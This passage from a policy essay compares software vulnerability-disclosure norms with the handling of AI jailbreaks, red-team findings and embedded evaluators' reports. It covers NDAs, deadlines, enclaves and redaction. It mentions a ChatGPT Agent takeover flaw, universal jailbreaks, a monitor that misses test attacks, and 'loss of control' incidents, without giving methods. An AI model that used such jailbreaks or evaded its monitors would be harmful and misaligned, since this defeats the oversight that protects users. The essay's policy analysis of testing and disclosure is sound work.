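| Keeping developers willing to give access | Yes | Yes | Both, if the developer insists |

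The danger of misuse can justify withholding an attack method long after the flaw is fixed, since variants may still work on the same model or another company's. Hiding the flaw's existence is harder to defend. "This model gave dangerous biological answers in some tests last spring, and the company has since added a filter" is of little use to an attacker. Before the fix, reporting the flaw could encourage people to try an attack, which might justify a short delay.

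In a 2025 post on CAISI's two ChatGPT Agent findings, OpenAI itself disclosed that an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites, and that the attack worked about half the time. The company presented the case as a success for cooperation with government testers.

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty bans participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks, and only the access argument could justify a ban that broad. But that argument fits a bounty badly, because most participants see few secrets. It also has no natural limit, since a developer could use it to demand silence about anything by saying that it would otherwise stop inviting people. The danger argument fits a bounty better, but it covers only the prompts and the model's answers, not a participant's statement that she found a flaw and Anthropic fixed it.

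### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google announced a way for a developer and an evaluator to run a test without showing each other their secrets. Previously, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator had to risk handing over its prompts or the developer had to risk handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

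The new method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its secret prompts and the code for its test.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power.
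3. Both ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software inside it. The signature comes from a secret key built into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for the key. Each side can therefore check that a genuine chip is running the software it expects.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they first exchange dummy versions of the model or the test.
5. Each side uploads its real files to the enclave in encrypted form. The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the prompts.
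6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts that would reveal a secret, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, had never shown to any model. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that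 wrote the software, describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute. That trial, in 2024, used only public material, including the old GPT-2 model.

The protection was incomplete. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run Gemini on open-source components alone, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, and AVERI accepted this. The method also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Larger models would need many linked machines. The team found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

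This approach removes only some of the arguments for confidentiality. It nearly eliminates the worry that test questions will leak to the developer, and it protects the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. It does not protect the secrets an embedded evaluator learns from source code, training records or conversations with staff. NIST plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers' intellectual property and other people's sensitive data, which could also ease some of the legal duties.

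Testing a model in an enclave doesn't make dangerous findings safer to publish. It also creates a new problem, because the developer can't fix a flaw, or judge whether a report reveals too much, until the evaluator shares the prompts that exposed the flaw. Developers may invite more testers if testing puts fewer secrets at risk, but a bad result would be just as embarrassing, and the parties would still have to agree on who may publish it.

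### What supporters concede

The developers accept that the public should learn much of what testers find. OpenAI told NIST in 2024 that it publishes key red-teaming findings so that others can learn from them, and in November 2026 it said public reporting by independent assessors gives people a clearer view of how labs manage risk. Under its September principles, assessors would challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", though the companies were still negotiating the terms that October.

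In a paper with AVERI and others, Google researchers concede that contracts and promises not to log prompts may fail to keep evaluators' test questions out of training data. The paper's concern is protecting those questions, but the same doubt about relying on promises applies to a reader who has only a developer's word that a redaction was harmless.

The Decoder reports that Amodei no longer considers transparency laws sufficient and wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks. Under such a law, a developer could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by refusing further outside testing, but it would still have trade secrets and dangerous instructions to protect.

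## The case for publishing flaws after a fixed delay

Software companies used to defend secrecy on much the same grounds as AI developers do now. Security researchers fought them over this for years, and most of the profession came to accept a compromise in which the company gets a limited time to fix a flaw, after which the finder may publish it whether or not a fix exists. Critics of OpenAI's NDAs have appealed to this norm, although software companies don't always follow it.

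### From secrecy to a deadline

In the 1990s many researchers practised full disclosure, publishing everything they knew about a flaw at once, sometimes with working attack code. They believed that companies fixed insecure software only when publicly shamed. The companies replied that publication let criminals attack customers before a patch existed, particularly when the flaw was hard to fix. Both sides eventually accepted coordinated disclosure, according to the lawyer Kendra Albert, whose account the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025).

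CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes researchers' reports to vendors, adopted an early version of the compromise. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that it would start disclosing flaws 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. Some people thought this was too slow. The security expert Alan Paller told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he admitted that CERT/CC could hardly please both camps. CERT/CC still defends the deadline in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, arguing that without an orderly route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel that they must publish immediately to force the vendor to act.

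Some of Google's researchers came to favor a fixed delay after more than a decade of letting each vendor choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The researchers also had growing evidence that attackers were finding the same flaws independently, so users could be at risk even while the finder kept quiet. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, therefore gives vendors 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

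Schneier argued in 2007 that private reporting was a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". A vendor has less reason to hurry if it knows the finder can never publish. An NDA that still applies after the fix, or even if the vendor never fixes the flaw, removes that threat.

### The present rules

CERT/CC and Project Zero set rules for what they publish themselves. Two other documents address the organisations that receive reports. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018), the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, gives vendors requirements and recommendations, and ISO confirmed it in 2024. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) to accept reports from the public and to publish a policy for handling them.

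| Source of the rule | Who must follow it | Wait before publication | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC, for flaws reported to it | 45 days, patched or not | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious; longer if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | Its own researchers | 90 days, or 30 days after the patch if the vendor meets that deadline | 14 days' grace for a patch that is nearly ready; a 7-day deadline if attackers are using the flaw |
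| ISO/IEC 29147 | Vendors that adopt the standard | None set | None needed |
| CISA's directive | US federal agencies, for their own systems | Only a "reasonably time-limited" wait | National security systems and some military and intelligence systems fall outside the directive |

In 2021, Google Project Zero added 30 days to its disclosure policy to give users time to install patches (Willis 2021). Under its 2020 rule, it published on day 90 regardless of the patch date, so a patch on day 89 left users one day to install it. Under the newer *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77. A vendor that uses the 14-day grace period gets no extra secrecy, because the details still come out by day 120.

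If a vendor calls a report invalid or says it won't issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details, marks the report "WontFix", and adds its own assessment of the vendor's response. It reasons that a problem doesn't need an embargo if the vendor refuses to treat it as a security flaw.

In July 2025 the team also began announcing the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details. Willis (2025) wanted to warn companies that build other firms' code into their own products, since they often take months to pass on a fix. He thought the announcement would help attackers little, because everyone knows that complex software has flaws.

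The ISO standard leaves the timing to the vendor. The only specific element it requires in a vendor's disclosure policy is a preferred way to make contact. It recommends a passage on publication, and a disclosure timeline is optional. However, the standard favours publishing. CSO, a security trade magazine that obtained a copy for a 2020 investigation, quotes the standard's reasoning that the long-term benefits of disclosure outweigh the short-term risk.

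Under CISA's directive, a federal agency may not restrict what people disclose about the flaws they report, except by asking them to wait a reasonable time. CISA's guidance adds that a wait of more than 90 days starts to look unreasonable. Once an agency has fixed the flaw, it should not try to limit publication at all. The directive sets no deadline for the fix. CISA cites a government survey in which more than nine in ten researchers wanted some deadline, but only 18% of those who expected one thought vendors should meet it whatever the circumstances.

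### What a CVE entry adds

A CVE entry gives a flaw one number that patch notes, scanning tools and news reports can all use, which helps because two researchers can describe the same flaw differently and a blog post can disappear. The vendor or a coordinator submits the record to the CVE list. According to CERT/CC, the record then goes to the public and to the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government runs.

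A vendor can't always keep a flaw off the CVE list by refusing to assign it a number. CERT/CC prefers to let vendors number flaws in their own products, but if a vendor declines, it will assign the number itself, at least for eligible flaws whose disclosure it has helped coordinate. It sends the number to the CVE list, a permanent record, even if it decides not to publish its own note.

The CVE list has gaps because it depends on people reporting flaws, so a product with no entries may be one that nobody has examined. MITRE has also admitted that it can no longer keep up with reports now that AI tools find so many bugs, an admission discussed by a guest on CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order* podcast. Even so, shared databases let researchers count flaws and measure how long vendors take to address them. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks out of its CVE entries, which makes the same research on AI models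 much harder.

### Whether publication makes vendors patch sooner

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimates, from the combined records of CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source projects patched faster than other vendors. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which the paper suggests might reflect CERT/CC's closer contact with vendors and the value of its analysis. A good coordinator may therefore speed up patches for reasons largely unrelated to publicity.

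The effect is harder to see in the raw data. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long publicly and privately disclosed flaws went without a patch, using 2001 to 2003 data that the same researchers had released. The curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This comparison can mislead, though. If researchers keep the worst flaws private and vendors patch the worst flaws first, privately disclosed flaws will appear to get patched faster even if publicity helps.

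Both analyses concern disclosure rather than deadlines. The evidence on deadlines comes mostly from Project Zero, which has an interest in showing that its policy works. As of July 2025, it had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that it counted as new or fixed, and had published 95 of them before a patch was available. Between February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

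Project Zero has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these fixes would have arrived on time anyway. The team also understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those with no deadline, so part of the gain may come from slower handling of other researchers' reports.

As of Google Project Zero's November 3 update, vendors had dealt with 57 of its 2026 reports, 54 of them within 90 days. The makers of FreeType, a font library, closed four reports in four days or less each. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 84 to 101 days to close each of its four. Six other reports were past the deadline with no fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products.

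A study of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, counts against this case. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, publishing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and created no sense of urgency among companies. Kenna sold software for managing vulnerabilities, and the sample leaves out every flaw that attackers ignored. The study also concerns working attack code, which helps an attacker more than a notice that a flaw exists.

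On balance, publicity probably speeds up patches, and deadlines seem to help, but nobody has isolated the effect of a deadline. All of this evidence concerns conventional software, so it can't show whether an AI developer would retrain a model sooner because a tester was about to publish.

### Bounties that buy silence

Companies often use contracts to avoid the software norm of publishing flaws after a fixed delay. In *Everything Old Is New Again*, a security conference talk, Albert (2025) argued that paid bounties had broken the old bargain. Companies route reports through a bounty platform and accept them only from people who agree to confidentiality terms, some of which forbid publication forever. Albert wants platforms and companies to ban such terms.

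Bugcrowd told CSO in 2020 that 90% of its bug bounty programs were invite-only, which CSO took to mean that they required an NDA. That is a share of programs, so it doesn't show how many reports become public. Neither Bugcrowd nor HackerOne appears to publish that number. *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), by binreaper, an anonymous researcher who takes part in bounties, urges platforms to disclose how many reports companies suppress.

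binreaper compared the terms of five platforms as of March 2026. Intigriti requires the approval of both the company and the platform before a researcher may publish. Zerocopter's duty of confidentiality ends five years after the agreement does. YesWeHack has no procedure for requesting publication, and it tells researchers to delete their reports when a program ends. The author has a stake in the dispute, but quotes the terms at length.

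binreaper also points out a weakness in HackerOne's last-resort right to publish after 180 days. A company can close a report as merely informative or not applicable, and HackerOne tells researchers not to publish such reports without checking with the program. The company's decision that a flaw doesn't matter may then keep it secret. Under Project Zero's WontFix rule the same decision leads to publication.

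Some researchers refuse to sign confidentiality terms. Jonathan Leitschuh, who found a flaw in Zoom that affected millions of Mac users, turned down a bounty because it came with an NDA. He gave Zoom 90 days and then published, and Zoom fixed the flaw after bad press. Kevin Finisterre gave up $30,000 from the drone maker DJI for the same reason. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out programs that prohibit publication, and CERT/CC advises researchers to consider the legal effect of an NDA before they report a flaw.

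Katie Moussouris is probably the best-known critic. She persuaded Microsoft and the Pentagon to start paying for reports, worked as HackerOne's chief policy officer, and co-wrote the ISO standard. When OpenAI launched its bounty in 2023 with a ban on disclosure, she called the ban "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She said the best researchers won't accept an NDA for pay that isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about serious flaws OpenAI chooses not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment.

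Moussouris later said in Computer Weekly's *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software* that NDAs can make leaks more likely. A bounty usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, so later finders are unpaid, have signed no NDA and have little reason not to publish. She added that she often sees "a big pile of unfixed bugs" in these programs, including some at well-funded public companies. Her firm advises companies on disclosure, which may bias her view, but she has seen many programs from the inside.

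The platforms dispute this account. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told CSO that a private bounty lets a company that isn't ready for public reports build a relationship with a few researchers first. He also said that the default settings of HackerOne's reporting service let companies follow the ISO standard, and that HackerOne expels customers who punish researchers unreasonably. It had just removed Voatz, an online voting company. Rice also claimed that every open reporting program on HackerOne allows some kind of disclosure. CSO found that PayPal's only published route for reports ran through a private program whose terms forbade disclosure without PayPal's written approval.

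Rice has a point about companies that would otherwise accept no reports at all. His argument is a weak defence of keeping a flaw secret after the fix, though, since by then the company has had the help it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic follow an established practice in software by requiring bounty participants to stay silent about jailbreaks, but Moussouris and others have long attacked that practice as a breach of the norm.

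### Which testers the norm covers

Software companies also hire penetration testers, consultants who attack a system under contract and report to the client. Few people expect them to publish their findings. Hana, the pharmacist a company pays to test a chatbot before release, is in much the same position. Users don't yet depend on the chatbot, so they gain little from a public deadline, and the company might reasonably start the delay at release.

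A participant in a jailbreak bounty on a released model and Ben, the student with an ordinary account, have more in common with Leitschuh, because the flaws they find already affect customers. The software norm fits their cases much better than it fits Hana's paid work on an unreleased model.

### What counts as a fix

Project Zero counts a flaw as fixed when users can get a patch, and publishes 30 days after that date. A flaw in a language model may have no such date. If a new filter cuts Hana's jailbreak from 30 successes in 100 attempts to 2, the company could call the flaw fixed, and she could reasonably disagree.

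Under CERT/CC's rule, the 45 days start when the flaw is reported, so a disagreement over a fix would matter less. The finder could publish on the due date and give both rates, along with the company's view of whether 2 in 100 is acceptable. CERT/CC already publishes vendors' statements alongside its own notes, including statements that dispute its assessment.

OpenAI has argued that model safety problems are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. If a software vendor said that about a reported flaw, Project Zero would probably publish the flaw immediately. Doing the same with a working jailbreak that elicits dangerous biological answers would be reckless. Project Zero's rule is based on the assumption that vendors usually refuse to patch a bug because it is harmless, but an AI developer may take a jailbreak very seriously and still be unable to fix it completely.

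### Versions and the time to install a fix

Old software stays on people's computers until they update it, so they can use an entry that names the affected versions to check whether they are at risk. The time people take to update is also why Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for everyone in an afternoon, with nothing for users to install, so the extra 30 days protects hardly anyone.

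Some AI products are more like ordinary software. A company that releases a model's weights can't recall the copies people download. Business customers may build a product on one version of a hosted model and keep using that version after a newer one appears. Like the phone makers in Willis's account, these customers have to wait for someone else's fix and then pass it on. Early notice would help them, and delaying publication for a month after the fix could still be worthwhile.

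Waiting 90 days also risks losing the evidence, since nobody can reproduce a flaw in a hosted model once the company has changed the model, so someone independent would have to confirm the flaw when Hana reports it. A dated entry in a restricted record, like the ones Project Zero makes public at the deadline, would at least prove when she reported it.

### Rival models and the people who need to know

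One jailbreak can work on several companies' models. The closest parallel in software is a flaw in a shared component or common standard. ISO considers coordination especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. CERT/CC may tell vendors about a flaw even if their products are unaffected, along with outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure who could help or are at risk.

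Project Zero found that sharing reports under embargo increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches, and led to inconsistent choices about whom to include. It now generally declines to share reports with third parties. Moussouris objects to laws that require companies to notify governments of unfixed flaws for a similar reason. She thinks each additional recipient makes a leak to criminals or hostile states more likely.

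The case for telling rival AI developers about a flaw is still strong, because they can't protect their users from a flaw they don't know about. The jailbreak bounties' terms appear to forbid participants from telling other developers without permission, while ordinary coordinated disclosure would allow it. A common deadline would also stop the slowest company from deciding when the other companies' customers hear about the flaw.

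Users can't patch a hosted chatbot, but they can stop relying on it if they know about a flaw, as a hospital could if its chatbot gave out overdose instructions. ISO expects a vendor's advisory to cover the affected products, the impact, the severity and the remedy, and most of that would be just as useful for a model. It's less clear who would publish the advisory if the developer wouldn't. CERT/CC chooses reports partly by their scope and severity, and it might turn down a jailbreak that breaches no security property.

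### Deadlines when no complete fix exists

Many flaws in AI models have no complete fix, so a strict deadline would often expire with the flaw still there. Hardware makers have faced the same problem. Chips take a long time to patch, and MIT teaching material on disclosure gives a window of 90 to more than 180 days. The processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown got the longest extension Project Zero has granted, at 216 days. Project Zero has extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines, and it applies the same policy to hardware as to software.

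Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little harm. Few flaws reach the deadline without a patch, and those that do usually get one soon afterwards. A typical report also describes just one of the several weaknesses that an attacker would have to combine, so most attackers still have substantial work to do. Project Zero concedes that some attackers wait for published flaws that are easy to exploit.

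Those reasons don't hold for a universal jailbreak. The flaw may last as long as the model does, and an attacker may only need to copy a piece of text. Publishing the exact prompt on day 90 could therefore do more harm than publishing a typical software bug. How much more depends on what attackers do with published jailbreaks, which can't be determined from the software studies.

A deadline can still be worthwhile if it applies to a description of the flaw. On day 90 Hana could publish the kind of dangerous answer she got, how often she got it, the model version, and what the company had done about it. The company would have had three months to reduce the risk and prepare a response, and a reason to use them well, since readers would see the failure rate.

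Secrecy also offers protection for less time as people find flaws faster. CISA tells agencies to assume that a criminal may already have found any flaw that a well-meaning researcher reports. Lawfare has argued that AI tools shorten the time defenders have to respond. If a jailbreak is already circulating among people who want to misuse it, secrecy mainly keeps customers and rival developers from learning about it. Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are using could also apply to jailbreaks, with the prompt withheld.

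### What would carry over

Suppose Hana, using her own account, finds a universal jailbreak for three companies' released models on March 1. She reports it to all three that day. By March 8 she announces that each company has a report and that the deadline for publication is May 30, without describing the method. On May 30 she publishes the failure rates and the companies' responses, whether or not anyone has finished a fix. She withholds the prompt until an independent expert judges that it no longer works on any widely used model and would not help anyone develop new attacks, so she may never publish it.

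This schedule keeps the parts of the software disclosure norm that don't depend on a complete fix. The delay starts when the flaw is reported, the finder can publish without the company's consent, and every affected company learns of the flaw at the same time. The schedule drops the automatic release of technical details. It also needs an outside body that can confirm a flaw early and keep a numbered record, as CERT/CC and the CVE list do for software.

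Hana could follow most of this schedule today as an uninvited researcher, although a company's usage rules might still get in the way. On its security page, OpenAI asks people who send it encrypted incident reports to share the information "unconditionally", which leaves little room for attaching a deadline. As a participant in either company's jailbreak bounty, she couldn't follow the schedule, because her NDA would cover the failure rates as well as the prompt. The companies could let confidentiality lapse after 90 days for everything except the prompts and the dangerous answers, which would remove this obstacle without exposing any jailbreaks.

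## The case for letting testers control their own findings

A publication deadline does little for a tester if the company can rewrite her report before the date arrives or close her account the day after. Evaluators who work under contract therefore also want to decide what their reports conclude, and researchers who test products without a contract want companies to promise not to punish them for testing and publishing. Both groups argue that the company with the most to lose from a finding shouldn't decide whether it is published.

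### The evaluators' conditions

In September 2026 evaluators published an open letter with minimum conditions for their work at AI companies. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the labs, and protection from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues, who cite the AI Evaluator Forum for the minimum conditions, add that evaluators should disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

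Control over the text would not be enough without the other conditions. A company could keep its promise about editing by publishing every word of a harsh report, then invite a different evaluator next time, and other evaluators would learn that harsh reports can lose them access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators get very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies in the absence of uniform rules.

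Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is hard to reconcile with the condition on commercial ties. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

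Charnock and colleagues think a strict conflict-of-interest rule that excluded everyone with past connections to an AI developer would be impractical, because so few people have the expertise. They prefer disclosure, rotation of staff between reviews, and cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a company they assessed or one of its rivals. A large contract between the evaluator's employer and the developer is harder to excuse, because it gives the whole firm a reason to avoid offending the developer.

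### What Amodei and OpenAI offered

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access. Its members would get desks, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could publish key findings "without editorial control", but the company could still redact some information. Charnock and colleagues list his four grounds for redaction, which are that the information is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. The company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable.

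The table applies these grounds to an invented report on how well a company monitors its AI agents.

| What the draft contains | May the company cut it? |
|---|---|
| "The monitor missed 31 of our 100 test attacks." | No, it is merely unfavorable |
| The technical details of an attack that still works | Yes, as security-sensitive |
| The company lawyers' advice on whether to warn customers | Yes, as legally privileged |
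| The number of chips that trained the newest model | Yes, as commercially sensitive |
| The name of a customer whose files an agent opened | Yes, as a third party's confidential information |
| "Managers postponed the repair by two months to meet the March launch." | Arguable |

The last row is difficult because a launch schedule is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense, but readers would want to know that the repair was delayed. An evaluator with editorial control could write, without revealing any dates, that managers had postponed the repair for commercial reasons. If the company controlled the wording, it could remove that sentence.

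OpenAI made a similar offer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access on September 12, and days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI also wanted the developer and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts. That is a reasonable way to plan the work, but it gives the developer a say over which questions the assessors can answer.

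These public statements didn't settle the terms of any contract. The White House accord that AI executives signed later that month includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but leaves open how the reviews should work.

### Four levels of public reporting

Amodei's formula covers what a company may remove from a report, but a report can also be too short to be useful. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure and assume that the developer privately receives the full findings at every level. The table shows what the public would learn about one invented review at each level.

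| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | The company faces no outside pressure to fix anything |
| A statement | Evaluators examined the company's monitoring in June | Readers may mistake the review for a clean bill of health |
| A summary | The monitor missed 31 of 100 attacks, the evaluators couldn't see two of the systems, and they recommend three changes | Readers can't examine the evidence |
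| A detailed report | All of this, plus how the evaluators designed the attacks, what they found in each test, what they couldn't settle, and which contract terms limited them | Review takes longer, and the text could expose more secrets |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. The detail lets readers separate well-supported conclusions from tentative ones, which matters because the methods are still crude. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are difficult to generalize beyond the specific settings of the test. A reader who sees only "31 of 100" can't judge whether real attacks would resemble the test ones.

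A more detailed report is more likely to reveal a secret, so the developer needs some way to remove one. But if it may cut whatever it likes, it is likely to cut embarrassing passages too. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend defining the permitted cuts narrowly. The developer would also get a limited time to point out factual errors. If the two sides still disagreed, they could publish the disagreement with the findings.

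METR's Frontier Risk Report is a precedent for letting testers control their findings. It drew partly on nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the four had a right to approve the text. METR and Redwood had less control over what they published from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms.

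Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. They think it might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but would let a company suppress the reports that matter most. The clause would amount to a right of approval with a small deterrent, since readers would know that a report existed and might ask why they couldn't see it. They recommend a guarantee that developers can't block findings.

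### The talks of October 2026

Contract negotiations went less smoothly than the September statements suggested. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that as recently as October 5, about three weeks after Amodei's offer, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets.

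By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved, according to one person familiar with the matter. The person presumably meant that Anthropic had made concessions, judging by what the company then told Reuters.

Anthropic replied that seeking significant control did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open the possibility that it described some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it keeps a right to approve reports while the two sides get to know each other.

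Some evidence supports the part about established evaluators. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the public summary but required METR's approval of the final text, according to Tom's Guide. It's unclear which rule would apply to Faculty. Accenture is an established business partner, but embedded evaluation is new to both companies, and in October Anthropic was still settling what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, its first embedded evaluator could publish only what Anthropic approves, contrary to Amodei's offer.

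OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. How much evaluators can publish therefore depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw contract language that labs already use with certain evaluators, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, an evaluator's own work product is confidential. With a definition that broad, a company can give up the right to approve a report's text and still control most of what is in it.

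Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the companies' positions, and people on one side of a negotiation may present the other side's opening demands as its final position. But both companies' replies confirm that they wanted some control beyond correcting errors.

### What the companies have agreed since

On October 22 METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They did the work between July 21 and August 11, under terms that predate the autumn's promises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, as agreed, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future reviews.

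OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with four embedded evaluators go further, at least for Apollo Research. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess, whereas under the summer's terms a reader might not have known that anything was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

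According to thezvi, the other agreements differ considerably. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR had proposed a broader survey and asked to analyse internal incidents.

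The dispute has therefore moved from the wording of reports to what evaluators get to see. An evaluator who controls every word of a report on one training run still can't describe problems elsewhere in the company. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

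Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, also criticised the agreements, which Thezvi reports they see as making it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors haggle with OpenAI over small improvements in access during his last week there, although Altman had already promised employee-like access. All three have a grievance against the company, but they also know its practices firsthand. Thezvi adds that OpenAI's stated reason for firing them concerned improper sharing of information with outside collaborators, which could discourage remaining staff from talking to evaluators.

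### Would evaluators leak secrets to rivals?

The main objection to giving evaluators control is the companies' fear, already described, that secrets would reach their rivals.

However, an approval right helps protect secrets only in published reports. An evaluator could still copy a file or describe a training method to a friend at another lab. Physical controls and employment rules address those risks better. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers, who used OpenAI's own devices and never took them off the premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, limits on taking notes offsite, and logs of what evaluators open. But too much supervision can stop an evaluator from following up an unexpected finding, and long cooling-off periods make it hard to recruit good people.

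A published report can also reveal a secret by accident, because an outsider may not realise that a harmless-looking detail would help a competitor. The developer is best placed to spot such details, so it should see a draft. The evaluators have largely accepted this, but they and the developers still disagree about who has the final say on a passage that the developer calls secret and the evaluator thinks is only embarrassing.

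OpenAI's November protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution. Whoever settles such disputes should be independent of the managers the report criticises, and a company's board might not be independent enough. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body, with a largely unredacted report. A regulator could then act on evidence that the public can't see. Charnock and colleagues concede that this may make developers less willing to host evaluators.

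Besides protecting trade secrets, a company might want control over findings to limit its legal risk. Charnock and colleagues mention developers' fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties with legal consequences. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company facing such a suit has an obvious interest in keeping damaging findings unpublished, whether or not they contain trade secrets. A right to approve publication would serve that interest, but a right to redact only on Amodei's four grounds mostly wouldn't.

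The objection is a good reason for redaction and strict internal security, but a poor reason to let the developer approve the conclusions.

### Why researchers without a contract stay quiet

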